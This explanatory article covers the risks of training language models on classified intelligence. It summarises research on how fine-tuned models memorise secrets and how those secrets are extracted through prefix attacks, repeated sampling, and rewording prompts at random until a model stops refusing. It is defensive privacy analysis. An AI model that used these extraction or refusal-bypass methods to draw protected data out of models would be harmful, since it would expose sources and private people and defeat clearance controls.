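# Training AI Models on Classified Intelligence: Leakage and Security Risks

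## The March 2026 report and the basic terms

The US military and intelligence agencies use large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to search, summarise and analyse classified documents. As far as the public knows, these models have only read such documents when answering a question. On 17 March 2026, James O'Donnell reported in MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could then become part of the models.

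O'Donnell relied on three unnamed sources. One was a US defense official speaking on background, which means a reporter may use the information but not the name. The other two were familiar with how such operations work, so they could describe the usual practice but had not necessarily seen this plan. The Pentagon did not comment.

The training would take place in an accredited data centre, one that the government has approved to hold classified projects. Engineers would pair a copy of a company's model with classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The official said the Pentagon first wanted to test how well models perform after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite imagery.

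Other outlets soon repeated the story, including The Decoder in *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* and Engadget in *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Both headlines sound firmer than O'Donnell's wording, which described plans under discussion. Engadget guessed that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which had just signed agreements with the Pentagon, would probably take part, and that Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon, probably would not.

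### Reading a document and training on it

In a hypothetical one-page surveillance report, a CIA officer writes that on the night of 3 May a dock clerk on the agency's payroll counted eleven missile crates coming off a freighter, the *Halden Star*, at Port Calder.

A language model takes in text cut into short pieces called tokens and uses billions of stored numbers, its weights, to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Running a finished model in this way is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. If an analyst pastes the Port Calder report into her prompt and asks how many crates came ashore, the model can output "eleven" because the word is in its input. If she then opens a new session without the report, the model no longer has the information needed to produce that answer.

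Copies of the report may remain elsewhere, though. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, warns that text given to an ordinary commercial service could be cached temporarily where the provider can see it, or used in later training.

Retrieval automates the work of finding documents and pasting them into a prompt, which nobody could do by hand for a whole archive. The documents are stored in a searchable library, typically a vector database, which indexes passages by meaning and not only by keyword. When the analyst asks about Port Calder, software searches the library and puts the matching passages in the prompt next to her question. The model then does ordinary inference. In the government systems that German describes, the library holds only documents that the analyst has clearance to read, and the software often wipes questions and answers when the session ends.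 The analyst can no longer get the crate count from the model once an administrator deletes the report from the library or closes her account.

Training does change the weights. A training program runs the same report through the model and, at each point, compares the model's probabilities with the token that comes next. The usual measure of error is L = −log p, where p is the model's probability for the correct token. Suppose that after the words "the clerk counted" the model gives "eleven" a probability of 0.01, so the error is about 4.6. (These figures are invented too.) For each weight w, the program calculates ∂L/∂w, the rate at which the error changes as w changes, and replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. This moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. After several passes over the report, the probability of "eleven" might rise to 0.6 and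 the error fall to about 0.5.

From then on, the model might produce the number from its weights alone, without the report, for the analyst or anyone else who can ask it. It might also fail to, since training on a document does not guarantee that a model can reproduce it.

Companies train their general models on enormous bodies of text, which costs too much to be worth repeating for a collection of intelligence reports. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data, is cheaper. O'Donnell's article describes a copy of a model paired with classified data, which sounds like fine-tuning.

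Engineers can let fine-tuning alter every weight in the copy, or they can freeze the copy and train a small add-on called an adapter. In the common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a grid of weights W stays fixed and the model calculates with W + BA, where B and A are two much thinner grids that training fills in. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B and A are each 8 numbers across on their thin side, together they hold 65,536, or 0.4% of that. Whatever the model learns from the Port Calder report lies in B and A. An agency could detach the adapter, store it securely, or keep several for different groups of users, and the base model would stay unchanged.

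### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

The US classifies information at three levels, based on how much harm its disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see information up to a given level. The Pentagon has a parallel scale for its computer networks. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), Impact Level 6 covers networks that handle secret data, and Impact Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

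To read a classified document, a person must have both a clearance and a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires that particular information. For the most sensitive material, agencies also set up compartments, which are open only to people they have approved by name.

For example, an analyst who tracks arms shipments needs the crate count in the Port Calder report but hardly ever needs to know that it came from a dock clerk. That detail could get the clerk killed, because a port employs few enough clerks that he could be identified. The CIA might therefore circulate the count at Secret and keep the source in a Top Secret compartment. Even a colleague with a Top Secret clearance would not learn about the clerk unless the agency had admitted him to that compartment. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, similarly told German that an analyst working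 on Iraq has no reason to read what covert sources report about Chinese military technology.

An ordinary filing system can enforce these rules because every document has markings and every reader has a list of permissions. A model's weights have no such markings. If engineers fine-tune one model on both versions of the Port Calder report, the information about the crate count and the clerk influences the same weights.

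### What was new

The Pentagon had been training AI on its own material for years before O'Donnell's article. The best-known case is Project Maven, which the Brennan Center describes as a pilot project with leading technology companies to build AI that sifts and interprets drone and satellite footage. Computer vision models like these take an image and typically return a short output, such as the label "truck" and a box around the truck.

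Language models had also reached the classified networks. Anthropic's Claude was among the first, through a 2024 deal. German reports that the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services supplied the secure platforms and cloud services for it. According to The Decoder, the military has used such models to analyse targets in Iran. All of these uses were inference, meaning that the models answered questions about classified documents without any change to the weights the companies had delivered.

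Training a language model on classified intelligence would combine the two practices, and the combination differs from both. A vision model trained on drone footage may reveal something about that footage, but its normal output is too limited to contain much of it. A language model produces free text, and the Port Calder report is also text, so the model could in principle reproduce the whole page.

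The Decoder calls O'Donnell's article the first known indication that companies such as OpenAI or xAI might train their models directly on classified data. Outsiders can't rule out earlier cases, since an agency that had already done this in secret would have had no reason to announce it. The defense official wanted the change because it should make the models more accurate at certain tasks.

### The risks that people raised

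The article drew criticism at once. The main worries, from O'Donnell's piece and from later coverage of military AI, were these:

- If the whole department shares one model, people without the right clearance could get secrets out of it, as Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told O'Donnell.
- Secrets could escape to the outside world, which Mehta considered the lesser danger.
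- Some employees of AI companies would come into closer contact with classified data than before.
- An outsider who gained access to the model could, with the right prompts, draw out the contents of files used in training (German makes this point about companies' trade secrets as well as the CIA's).
- One assistant trained on everything an agency holds would put an end to compartments, in Raymond's view, because an analyst could simply ask it for the real names of covert sources.
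- An agency that reacts by holding data back may end up with a model that cannot do its job, a bind that Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls a Catch-22.
- Neither Congress nor the public knows what testing and safeguards stand behind the military's use of AI in general, a complaint that Senator Warren (2026) put to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter of 6 July.

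### From March to December 2026

The Pentagon already had two new suppliers for its classified networks when O'Donnell's article came out. OpenAI had signed on 27 February, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* mentions a similar arrangement for xAI's chatbot Grok. Anthropic had refused to continue without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

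On 1 May, in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) announced deals with eight companies to deploy their AI on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks for "lawful operational use". The companies were SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement covered deployment and did not mention training. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalising details, and the department gave no date for when the models would be available.

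Warren wrote her letter in response to those agreements. She asked for the full language of the contracts with all eight companies by 20 July, along with answers about surveillance, autonomous weapons, supplier selection and model testing. She did not ask whether anyone was training models on classified data, though the contracts might show this if the Pentagon provided them in full.

Some contract papers were released in September through a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. They cover the agreements, worth up to $200 million each, that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, and later amendments. The 2025 terms allowed the companies to receive briefings on military missions and threats, and "benchmarks datasets" for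 military uses. A benchmark is normally a set of test questions, so that clause is weak evidence of training. The contracts also list "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis as a hoped-for result, and that wording is closer to a description of training.

The most suggestive phrase in OpenAI's contract documents is the heading of a deliverable, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", quoted in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). One version of the contract defines mission models as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they seldom refuse a request. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this version was a draft and that the wording is in no contract now in force. The same heading appears in the February amendment that gave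 OpenAI access to the classified networks, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. "Refinement" could mean fine-tuning on classified reports or, just as plausibly, adjusting when the model refuses, which requires no classified data.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was moving its classified work off Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said about 90% had already moved and expected to finish by the end of September. He said the work on Palantir's Maven system had switched months earlier and its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Whether the department met the deadline is not publicly known. Michael also said Anthropic faced two designations under two different laws. A federal judge in California had overturned one in August, and a federal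 appeals court upheld the other on 25 September (The Next Web, October 2026). Anthropic is therefore an unlikely partner for now in any training on classified data.

Vincent also refers to "government-tuned" models that had recently come online on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform. This does not supply the missing confirmation, because GenAI.mil is for unclassified work and it is unclear from the phrase what the tuning consisted of.

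The Pentagon has since become harder to follow from outside. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in late November that experts were urging the Pentagon's renamed AI office to publish the kind of information its predecessor used to supply. As of early December 2026, the official statements, contract papers and news reports described here neither confirm nor rule out that anyone has trained a language model on classified US data. They also contain no results from the trial on unclassified imagery that was supposed to come first.

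## How secrets from training documents get stored in a model

If engineers fine-tune a model on the Port Calder report, the training program runs the same calculation at every token, whether the token is part of the crate count, the clerk's job or the word "the". The calculation has no way to mark a fact as something to learn from but not keep.

### What one training step does to a secret

The training loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. To get p, the model calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the correct token and p_i for each of the others. The update therefore pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − p and pushes each wrong token's score down in proportion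 to its probability.

When the model gives "eleven" a probability of 0.01 after "the clerk counted", the push toward that word is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. In "coming off a freighter", the model may already give "a" a probability of 0.9, so the push is only 0.1. A bigger push generally changes the weights more, so words the model could have predicted have little effect on them and surprising words have the most. In an intelligence report, the surprising words are often the names and numbers that made it secret.

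Suppose the report also gives the position of a warehouse as an eight-digit grid reference, which identifies one ten-metre square out of 100 million. A model with no information about the position can do no better on average than assign the correct square a probability of 1 in 100 million, which is a loss of about 26.6 bits (using base 2 logarithms). Training on thousands of other port reports would help the model predict words like "crates" and "freighter", and might also teach it roughly where Port Calder is. If the port covers four square kilometres, that still leaves 40,000 possible squares, or a loss of about 15 bits, which general skill can't reduce. If the loss on the position falls below 15 bits, the extra information came from this report or another that gives the same position, and it is now stored in the weights.

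In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call facts of this kind arbitrary, because the right answer is one of many and no pattern in the data points to it. Their main example is birthdays. They prove that a base model, which has had only general training, will get such facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appeared only once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, at least about a fifth of the model's answers should be invented. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match how often it is right, and training on a small archive several times can break that match. The result still gives reason to expect that a model asked about a source named in a single report will often produce a plausible wrong name.

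A model can reproduce a secret without having stored it, because some secrets are easy to guess. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) reports that up to 90% of the short names its models could reproduce did not count as memorized once the test allowed for how predictable the names were.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate memorization from general skill by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge. In the invented example, training raised the probability of "eleven" from 0.01 to 0.6, which cut the loss from 6.6 bits to 0.7. Suppose a second model, trained on similar reports but not this one, gives "eleven" a probability of 0.05, a loss of 4.3 bits. Then 2.3 bits of the improvement come from general skill, and the other 3.6 are information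 about this particular report, which Morris and colleagues call unintended memorization.

### Strings, associations and skill

A model can learn three things from the Port Calder report. It can store an exact string, such as the digits of the grid reference. It can store an association, for example that a clerk at this port works for the CIA, and use it to answer questions in new words. It can also get better at reading reports about arms shipments in general, which is what the Pentagon wants.

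The wording of the training data affects whether a model stores a string or an association. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion weights on invented facts, such as a metal that melts when cooled. They trained some models on one sentence repeated in two formats and others on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

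The researchers then asked new questions and graded the answers twice, once strictly and once giving credit for any answer that contained the fact. After training on repeated sentences, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one, because the models could often recite the fact without being able to use it. Training on varied examples cut the gap to 3 or 4 points.

An intelligence archive probably contains both patterns. A cable that officers paste word for word into a dozen summaries resembles the repeated sentence, while a source they discuss from different angles for years resembles the varied examples. Word order also affects what a model can recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". A model trained only on sentences that begin with the clerk's name might complete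 them correctly but fail when someone asks who the CIA's source at Port Calder is.

A model's failure to answer questions about a secret is weak evidence that the secret is gone. O'Neill and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on twenty facts, one after another, then tested it on the earlier ones. It answered only 1% of those questions correctly when trained on the same sentence repeated for each fact, compared with 46% when trained on varied examples. Yet for facts in the repeated-sentence runs on which the model now failed every question, the sentence's log-probability retained a median of 69% of its original rise.

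Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until their capacity is full and only then begin to generalize. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) suggests instead that memorization and generalization develop in parallel. Neither account gives engineers an obvious point to stop training after the model has learned the skill but before it has memorized the secrets.

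### How much a model can hold

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random tokens. Random tokens have no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter, and adding more data did not increase this. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 3 gigabytes, but this is a long extrapolation because the largest model in the capacity tests had only 20 million parameters.

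Other estimates vary. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which tested models on random labels, found only about 0.78 bits. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the room for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count suggests, partly because general knowledge takes up most of the space. The figure depends on the test, and none of these estimates predicts how many secrets a particular model will hold.

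Adapters are much smaller than full models, but they can still memorize a lot of data. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a very small model. A typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold 10 megabytes of fully compressed data, enough for about three million eight-digit grid references.

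Tan and colleagues also planted random eight-digit identifiers, which are close stand-ins for grid references, in the training data of a model with half a billion parameters, and trained it for three passes over the data. Each identifier carried 26.4 bits of information. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. Very roughly, this raises the probability of the right number from 1 in 90 million to 1 in 4 million after one appearance, 1 in 180 after four and 1 in 6 after sixteen. The model therefore stores some information about a number it sees in a single mention, but far too little to produce the number when asked.

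By contrast, the adapter in the same experiment stored none of the planted secrets during reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the program rewards the correct ones. The model rarely or never produced the secrets by chance, so the program had almost nothing to reward. If the "refinement" in OpenAI's contract papers means this kind of training, it would probably store fewer names and numbers than ordinary fine-tuning on reports. It would still store something, because in a separate arithmetic task the adapter retained some information about answers that the model often produced by itself.

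### Planting secrets and counting how many come back

Stored bits are a danger only if someone can recover a name or number from them. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how often that happens. Their 800 canaries were email addresses and phone numbers from a public dataset, each with the text that came before it. They mixed the canaries into 75,000 other training examples, planting 200 of them once, 150 twice, 150 five times, 120 ten times, 100 twenty times and 80 fifty times. They kept another 1,000 canaries out of the training data for comparison.

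They then trained adapters for four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. One of these, VaultGemma-1B, had already gone through its general training with differential privacy. Each adapter made three passes over the data, so a canary with ten copies came up thirty times. The experiment had three arms:

- ordinary fine-tuning
- fine-tuning with gradient clipping, which caps how far any one example can move the weights
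- differential privacy, which uses the same cap and adds random noise to the updates

To test for leaks, the researchers gave each model the text before a canary and counted a success if the address or number appeared in its most likely answer. They ran everything three times. The average success rates, in percent, were:

| Model and training | 1 copy | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
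| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | 0.8 | 9.1 | 46.9 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B, clipping | 0 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 40.8 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | 0 | 0.2 | 16.4 | 64.4 | 94.7 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 38.7 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B, ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B, clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 83.3 |
| VaultGemma-1B, ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 45.8 |
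| VaultGemma-1B, clipping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 45.0 |
| All four, differential privacy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clipping delayed the leaks in some models but didn't stop them at 50 copies, and Gemma-3-1B leaked more with it than without it. With differential privacy, none of the 9,600 attempts recovered a canary. Sampling ten answers for each canary, instead of taking the single most likely one, didn't recover any either. Noor and colleagues point out that a stronger attack might still succeed.

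Differential privacy reduced the models' accuracy. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-3.2-1B fell from 78.8% to 47.4%, and VaultGemma-1B fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about the same as guessing among the three possible answers. Gemma-2-2B fell less, from 86.5% to 73.8%. Some of the loss came from using identical settings in all three arms. In a second set of runs with settings chosen for each model, Gemma-2-2B fell only from 87.2% to 79.2%, and still no canaries leaked under differential privacy.

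Those second runs also undermine any ranking of the models by safety. Under ordinary fine-tuning with the new settings, Gemma-3-1B leaked 93.6% of the canaries with ten copies, compared with 1.1% before. Even for canaries with a single copy, the rate was about 30%, though it varied a lot between runs.

The main test used different canaries at each level of repetition, so the researchers checked the effect of repetition by planting the same 50 canaries in Gemma-2-2B's training data at different frequencies. The success rate was 0 with one copy of each canary, 0.36 with five and 0.90 with ten.

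These rates give a rough estimate for an imaginary archive that names 1,000 sources, of which 600 appear once, 300 appear five times and 100 appear ten times. Someone who knows the text leading up to each name could expect to recover 600 × 0 + 300 × 0.36 + 100 × 0.90 = 198 names. A colleague who has the Secret version of a report, with only the source removed, could be in that position.

The number 198 is only an illustration. The Gemma-2-2B rates in the table would give about 234, and the Gemma-3-1B rates would give about one. With Gemma-3-1B's second settings, the names that appear once or ten times alone would account for about 270.

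The experiment also differs from the Pentagon's plan. The models were small, the training used only adapters, and models may memorize email addresses and phone numbers differently from names in a report. Nearly half of the other training examples taught the models to pick out personal details, and the canary prompts were explicit requests for a missing private field. A model trained on ordinary reports might be less likely to supply one.

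### Names in hospital records

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic documents, including about 26,000 discharge letters and 2,553 pathology reports from a German hospital, plus a synthetic set of financial documents in seven languages. Personal names appeared only in the training inputs, never in the answers the models were trained to give.

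The main attack prompted a model with the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether its most likely continuation was that name. On the discharge letters, Llama-3.2-1B produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. When the attackers also supplied the first letter of the name, it gave 25 correct answers before fine-tuning and 91 after, but these covered only 15 different names each time. The base model is very unlikely to have seen these private letters, so its correct answers presumably came from guessing or from clues in the text. Fine-tuning seems to have exposed few new people here. A prompt disguised as a data-recovery task produced far more names from the dataset, but it did so with the base model too.

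Szep and colleagues also looked at what makes leakage more likely:

- **Frequency.** The number of times a name appeared in the letters explained less than 24% of the variation in how often it came out.
- **Language.** In the synthetic documents, names leaked more often in English and Spanish than in German, Italian and Swedish, typically by 2 to 4 percentage points.
- **Task.** Classifying financial documents leaked the most and extracting facts from pathology reports the least. The datasets differed in other ways too, and the researchers did not find that the type of task had a direct effect.
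- **Model size.** Larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, produced more correct names even before fine-tuning, but above 4 billion, fine-tuning did not consistently add to the number.

The result on frequency can be reconciled with that of Noor and colleagues, who held the format constant and changed only the number of copies. In the hospital letters, some of the most frequent names were in document headers, which the model did not need for its task. It memorized those names only when the researchers made the training steps about ten times larger. An agency therefore shouldn't rank its sources' exposure by number of mentions alone, because it also matters whether the model has to predict the names. If engineers train a model to predict the full text of each report, every name becomes a prediction target, as in the canary experiment.

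The researchers compared four defences. They applied two during training, differential privacy and a form of regularization that penalises the model for predicting chosen names. They applied the other two after training. An unlearning method called UnDial lowers the scores of chosen names, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer text with the names masked. The table gives the number of correct answers when the attackers supplied the first letter, with the hospital task score (out of 1) in brackets. Figures for the smaller model are averages over three to five runs, and those for the larger model come from single runs.

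| Training | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 (0.72) | 48 (0.74) |
| Differential privacy | 27.3 (0.70) | 50 (0.72) |
| UnDial | 29.0 (0.70) | 51 (0.64) |
| DPO | 31.0 (0.72) | 3 (0.70) |

Regularization made leakage from the discharge letters worse, raising the number of correct answers from 91 to 6,841 in a single run with the smaller model. The best defence for that model removed only about 40% of the leakage, and differential privacy did not reduce the larger model's leakage on this measure. Szep and colleagues explain that differential privacy limits the influence of each record, but one person's name can occur in many records. The absence of leaks at 50 copies in the canary experiment is therefore encouraging, but it is not ensured by the formal guarantee, which applies to a single record.

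### Images, larger models and real files

The Pentagon wanted to start with satellite imagery, so it matters how models memorize pictures. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned models on either pictures or written descriptions of various personas. Facts learned in one form carried over to the other, but recall was significantly worse. A model trained on a classified photograph might therefore reveal some of its contents in words. Among models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, greater size mainly improved recall within the same form. The experiments used portraits, which are very different from satellite images, so they don't show how much a model would store from an image of an airfield or a port.

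Even 27 billion parameters is probably small next to the models that the Pentagon's suppliers offer, although the companies rarely publish the sizes. The available evidence suggests that larger models memorize more. *A Prior-Aware Metric* also found this with its stricter measure, though generalization accounted for a growing share of what the larger models reproduced. *Don't Forget!* suggests that larger models may memorize more because some of the effects that make a model forget during training weaken as models grow. It is unknown how far the trend continues, or whether it applies to a brief fine-tuning run on a very large model.

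None of these experiments used real intelligence files, which might leak more or less than the test data did. Agencies often refer to a source by a code name, so the real name might appear once or never, which would make it hard for a model to store. But the source's job, location and travel dates might recur in dozens of reports, and the varied wording would help a model associate them. A model could then identify the Port Calder clerk without having trained on his name. An agency could test for this by adding invented sources, with their own jobs and travel dates, to a copy of its archive before training.

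## How stored secrets can be drawn out of a model

If fine-tuning has stored something about the Port Calder clerk in a model's weights, whether anyone can recover it depends on what they already know and what access they have to the model. An analyst who can only type questions has far fewer options than someone with a copy of the weights. The experiments below all used unclassified material, mostly emails, books and web pages, so their numbers are only a rough guide to the risk with intelligence reports.

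### Ordinary use

A model can reveal a secret to someone who isn't looking for one. For example, an analyst might ask about arms shipments and get an answer that includes a detail from a report she isn't cleared to read. She may not notice, because nothing in the answer shows where the detail came from.

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found that everyday prompts bring out less training text than deliberate attacks. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured the gap on three models whose training data is public, which let them search that data for matches to every output. When they prompted the models with everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data. The share was 1.4% to 2.8% with sentences from sources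 similar to the training data, and 9.0% to 13.6% with the openings of training documents.

An analyst would usually ask about subjects close to those in the reports, so the middle range is probably the most relevant. It could still be too low, because Barmina and colleagues did not test prompts that name a document's subject without quoting it, which analysts would write routinely.

The models also produced training text without a prompt. The share of these outputs with a long match ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, depending on the model and the data. Most of the matching text, such as software licences and code, appears many times in the training data, but in one model 6.6% of unprompted outputs contained a long passage that appears only once. All three were base models, and the extra training that turns a base model into an assistant could raise or lower these rates.

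The main limit on this kind of leak is that the user has no control over what comes out.

### Knowing the text around the secret

A colleague who has the Secret version of the Port Calder report, with the source removed, can do better by typing the words that lead up to the gap and letting the model continue. Researchers call this a prefix attack, and Noor and colleagues used it to show that leakage depends strongly on repetition.

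Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested targeted data extraction on emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose staff correspondence is public. They trained adapters for two small models on 14,500 ordinary emails plus 2,000 target emails, each containing a phone number. Half of the targets appeared once and the rest two to five times. The researchers counted an extraction as successful only if the model's most likely continuation had every digit of the phone number right.

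| Model | 1 appearance | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |

The rates for a single appearance are far above the 0% to 0.8% in Noor and colleagues' main runs. Part of the difference may come from the emails. People repeat their phone numbers in signatures, so a number the researchers planted once could also occur in the background emails or earlier in the prompt. Both models may also have seen Enron emails during their general training. The study compared levels of repetition, rather than numbers in and out of the training data, so it can't separate these effects. But one of Noor and colleagues' models leaked about 30% of single-copy canaries under different settings, so a high rate after one mention is plausible.

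Reports on hacking groups are perhaps the closest public equivalent to intelligence reports, since they describe an adversary's methods, targets and technical traces. In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on such material. They trained one on 5,093 records about software vulnerabilities and the other on 12,945 descriptions of attacks, each for fourteen passes over the data. They assumed an attacker who had a copy of the data with the sensitive items removed and used the remaining text as prompts.

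The table shows what share of the sensitive items in the training data leaked, first with no protection and then with a filter that uses a second language model (GPT-4o mini) to block suspicious prompts and rewrite answers.

| Type of item | Vulnerability model | With filter | Attack model | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses | 13.5% | 0% | 12.2% | 0% |
| Email addresses | 13.6% | 0% | 12.9% | 0% |
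| Domain names | 15.5% | 0% | 21.9% | 1.4% |
| Port numbers | 19.2% | 1.9% | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Software versions | 19.4% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 5.4% |

Some of these items are easy to guess, such as port 80, which is the standard port for web traffic and appears in many of the records. An IP address is much harder to guess, but the original reports were public, so the base model could have already seen some of them. The researchers also counted an item if it occurred anywhere in the training data, even if it had nothing to do with the report in the prompt, so an attacker might get a real address without learning which hacking group or victim it belonged to.

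A prefix attack works only if the attacker already has part of the document or can reconstruct its wording. Many people inside an agency meet this condition, because offices routinely circulate the same report in several versions.

### Asking many times

Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. If a model produces a secret with probability p on each query, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The formula in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) implies that a 95% chance requires at least log(0.05) / log(1 − p) queries, which is about 3/p when p is small.

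Applied to the rough probabilities from Tan and colleagues' experiment with eight-digit identifiers, the formula gives:

- about 17 queries for a number that appeared sixteen times in training (p = 1 in 6)
- about 540 for one that appeared four times (1 in 180)
- about 12 million for one that appeared once (1 in 4 million)

A short script could send 540 queries in an afternoon. Twelve million queries would be hard to hide from an administrator who reads the logs, and a cap on queries per user would stop a user from sending that many.

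An attacker who knows more of the surrounding text needs fewer tries to extract a secret. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, took 32 samples per document from a model with 2.8 billion parameters. About 8 samples were enough to get 90% of the measured effect when the prompt contained 16 tokens of the original text, and one was enough when it contained 64.

Persistent attacks have also worked against commercial chatbots, which have safeguards that the research models lack. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes an attack that recovered training text from an early version of ChatGPT by disrupting its normal conversational behaviour. The attack did not work on other models.

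Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, got much longer passages out of newer systems in August and September 2025. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and asked it to go on. If it refused, they varied the wording of the request at random until one version worked. Then they asked for more, sometimes hundreds of times, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

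| Model | Tries before it complied | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no refusal | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | no refusal | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so the results do not rank them. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less, and extraction failed with all four models for one of the thirteen books. It also failed, as expected, for a novel published after the models were trained. Newer models have replaced all four. The researchers had mostly picked books that an earlier study found another model had memorized heavily, and a report that occurs once in an archive would be much harder to extract.

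Short personal details are closer to what an intelligence service would want. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked three models for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees, leaving out addresses that follow an obvious pattern from the person's name. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, produced 15.5% of them within ten tries, and later training on unrelated facts raised that rate. When the researchers asked for a list of Enron addresses without supplying any surrounding text, the model gave 50 real ones, which made up 82% of its list.

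### Having the weights

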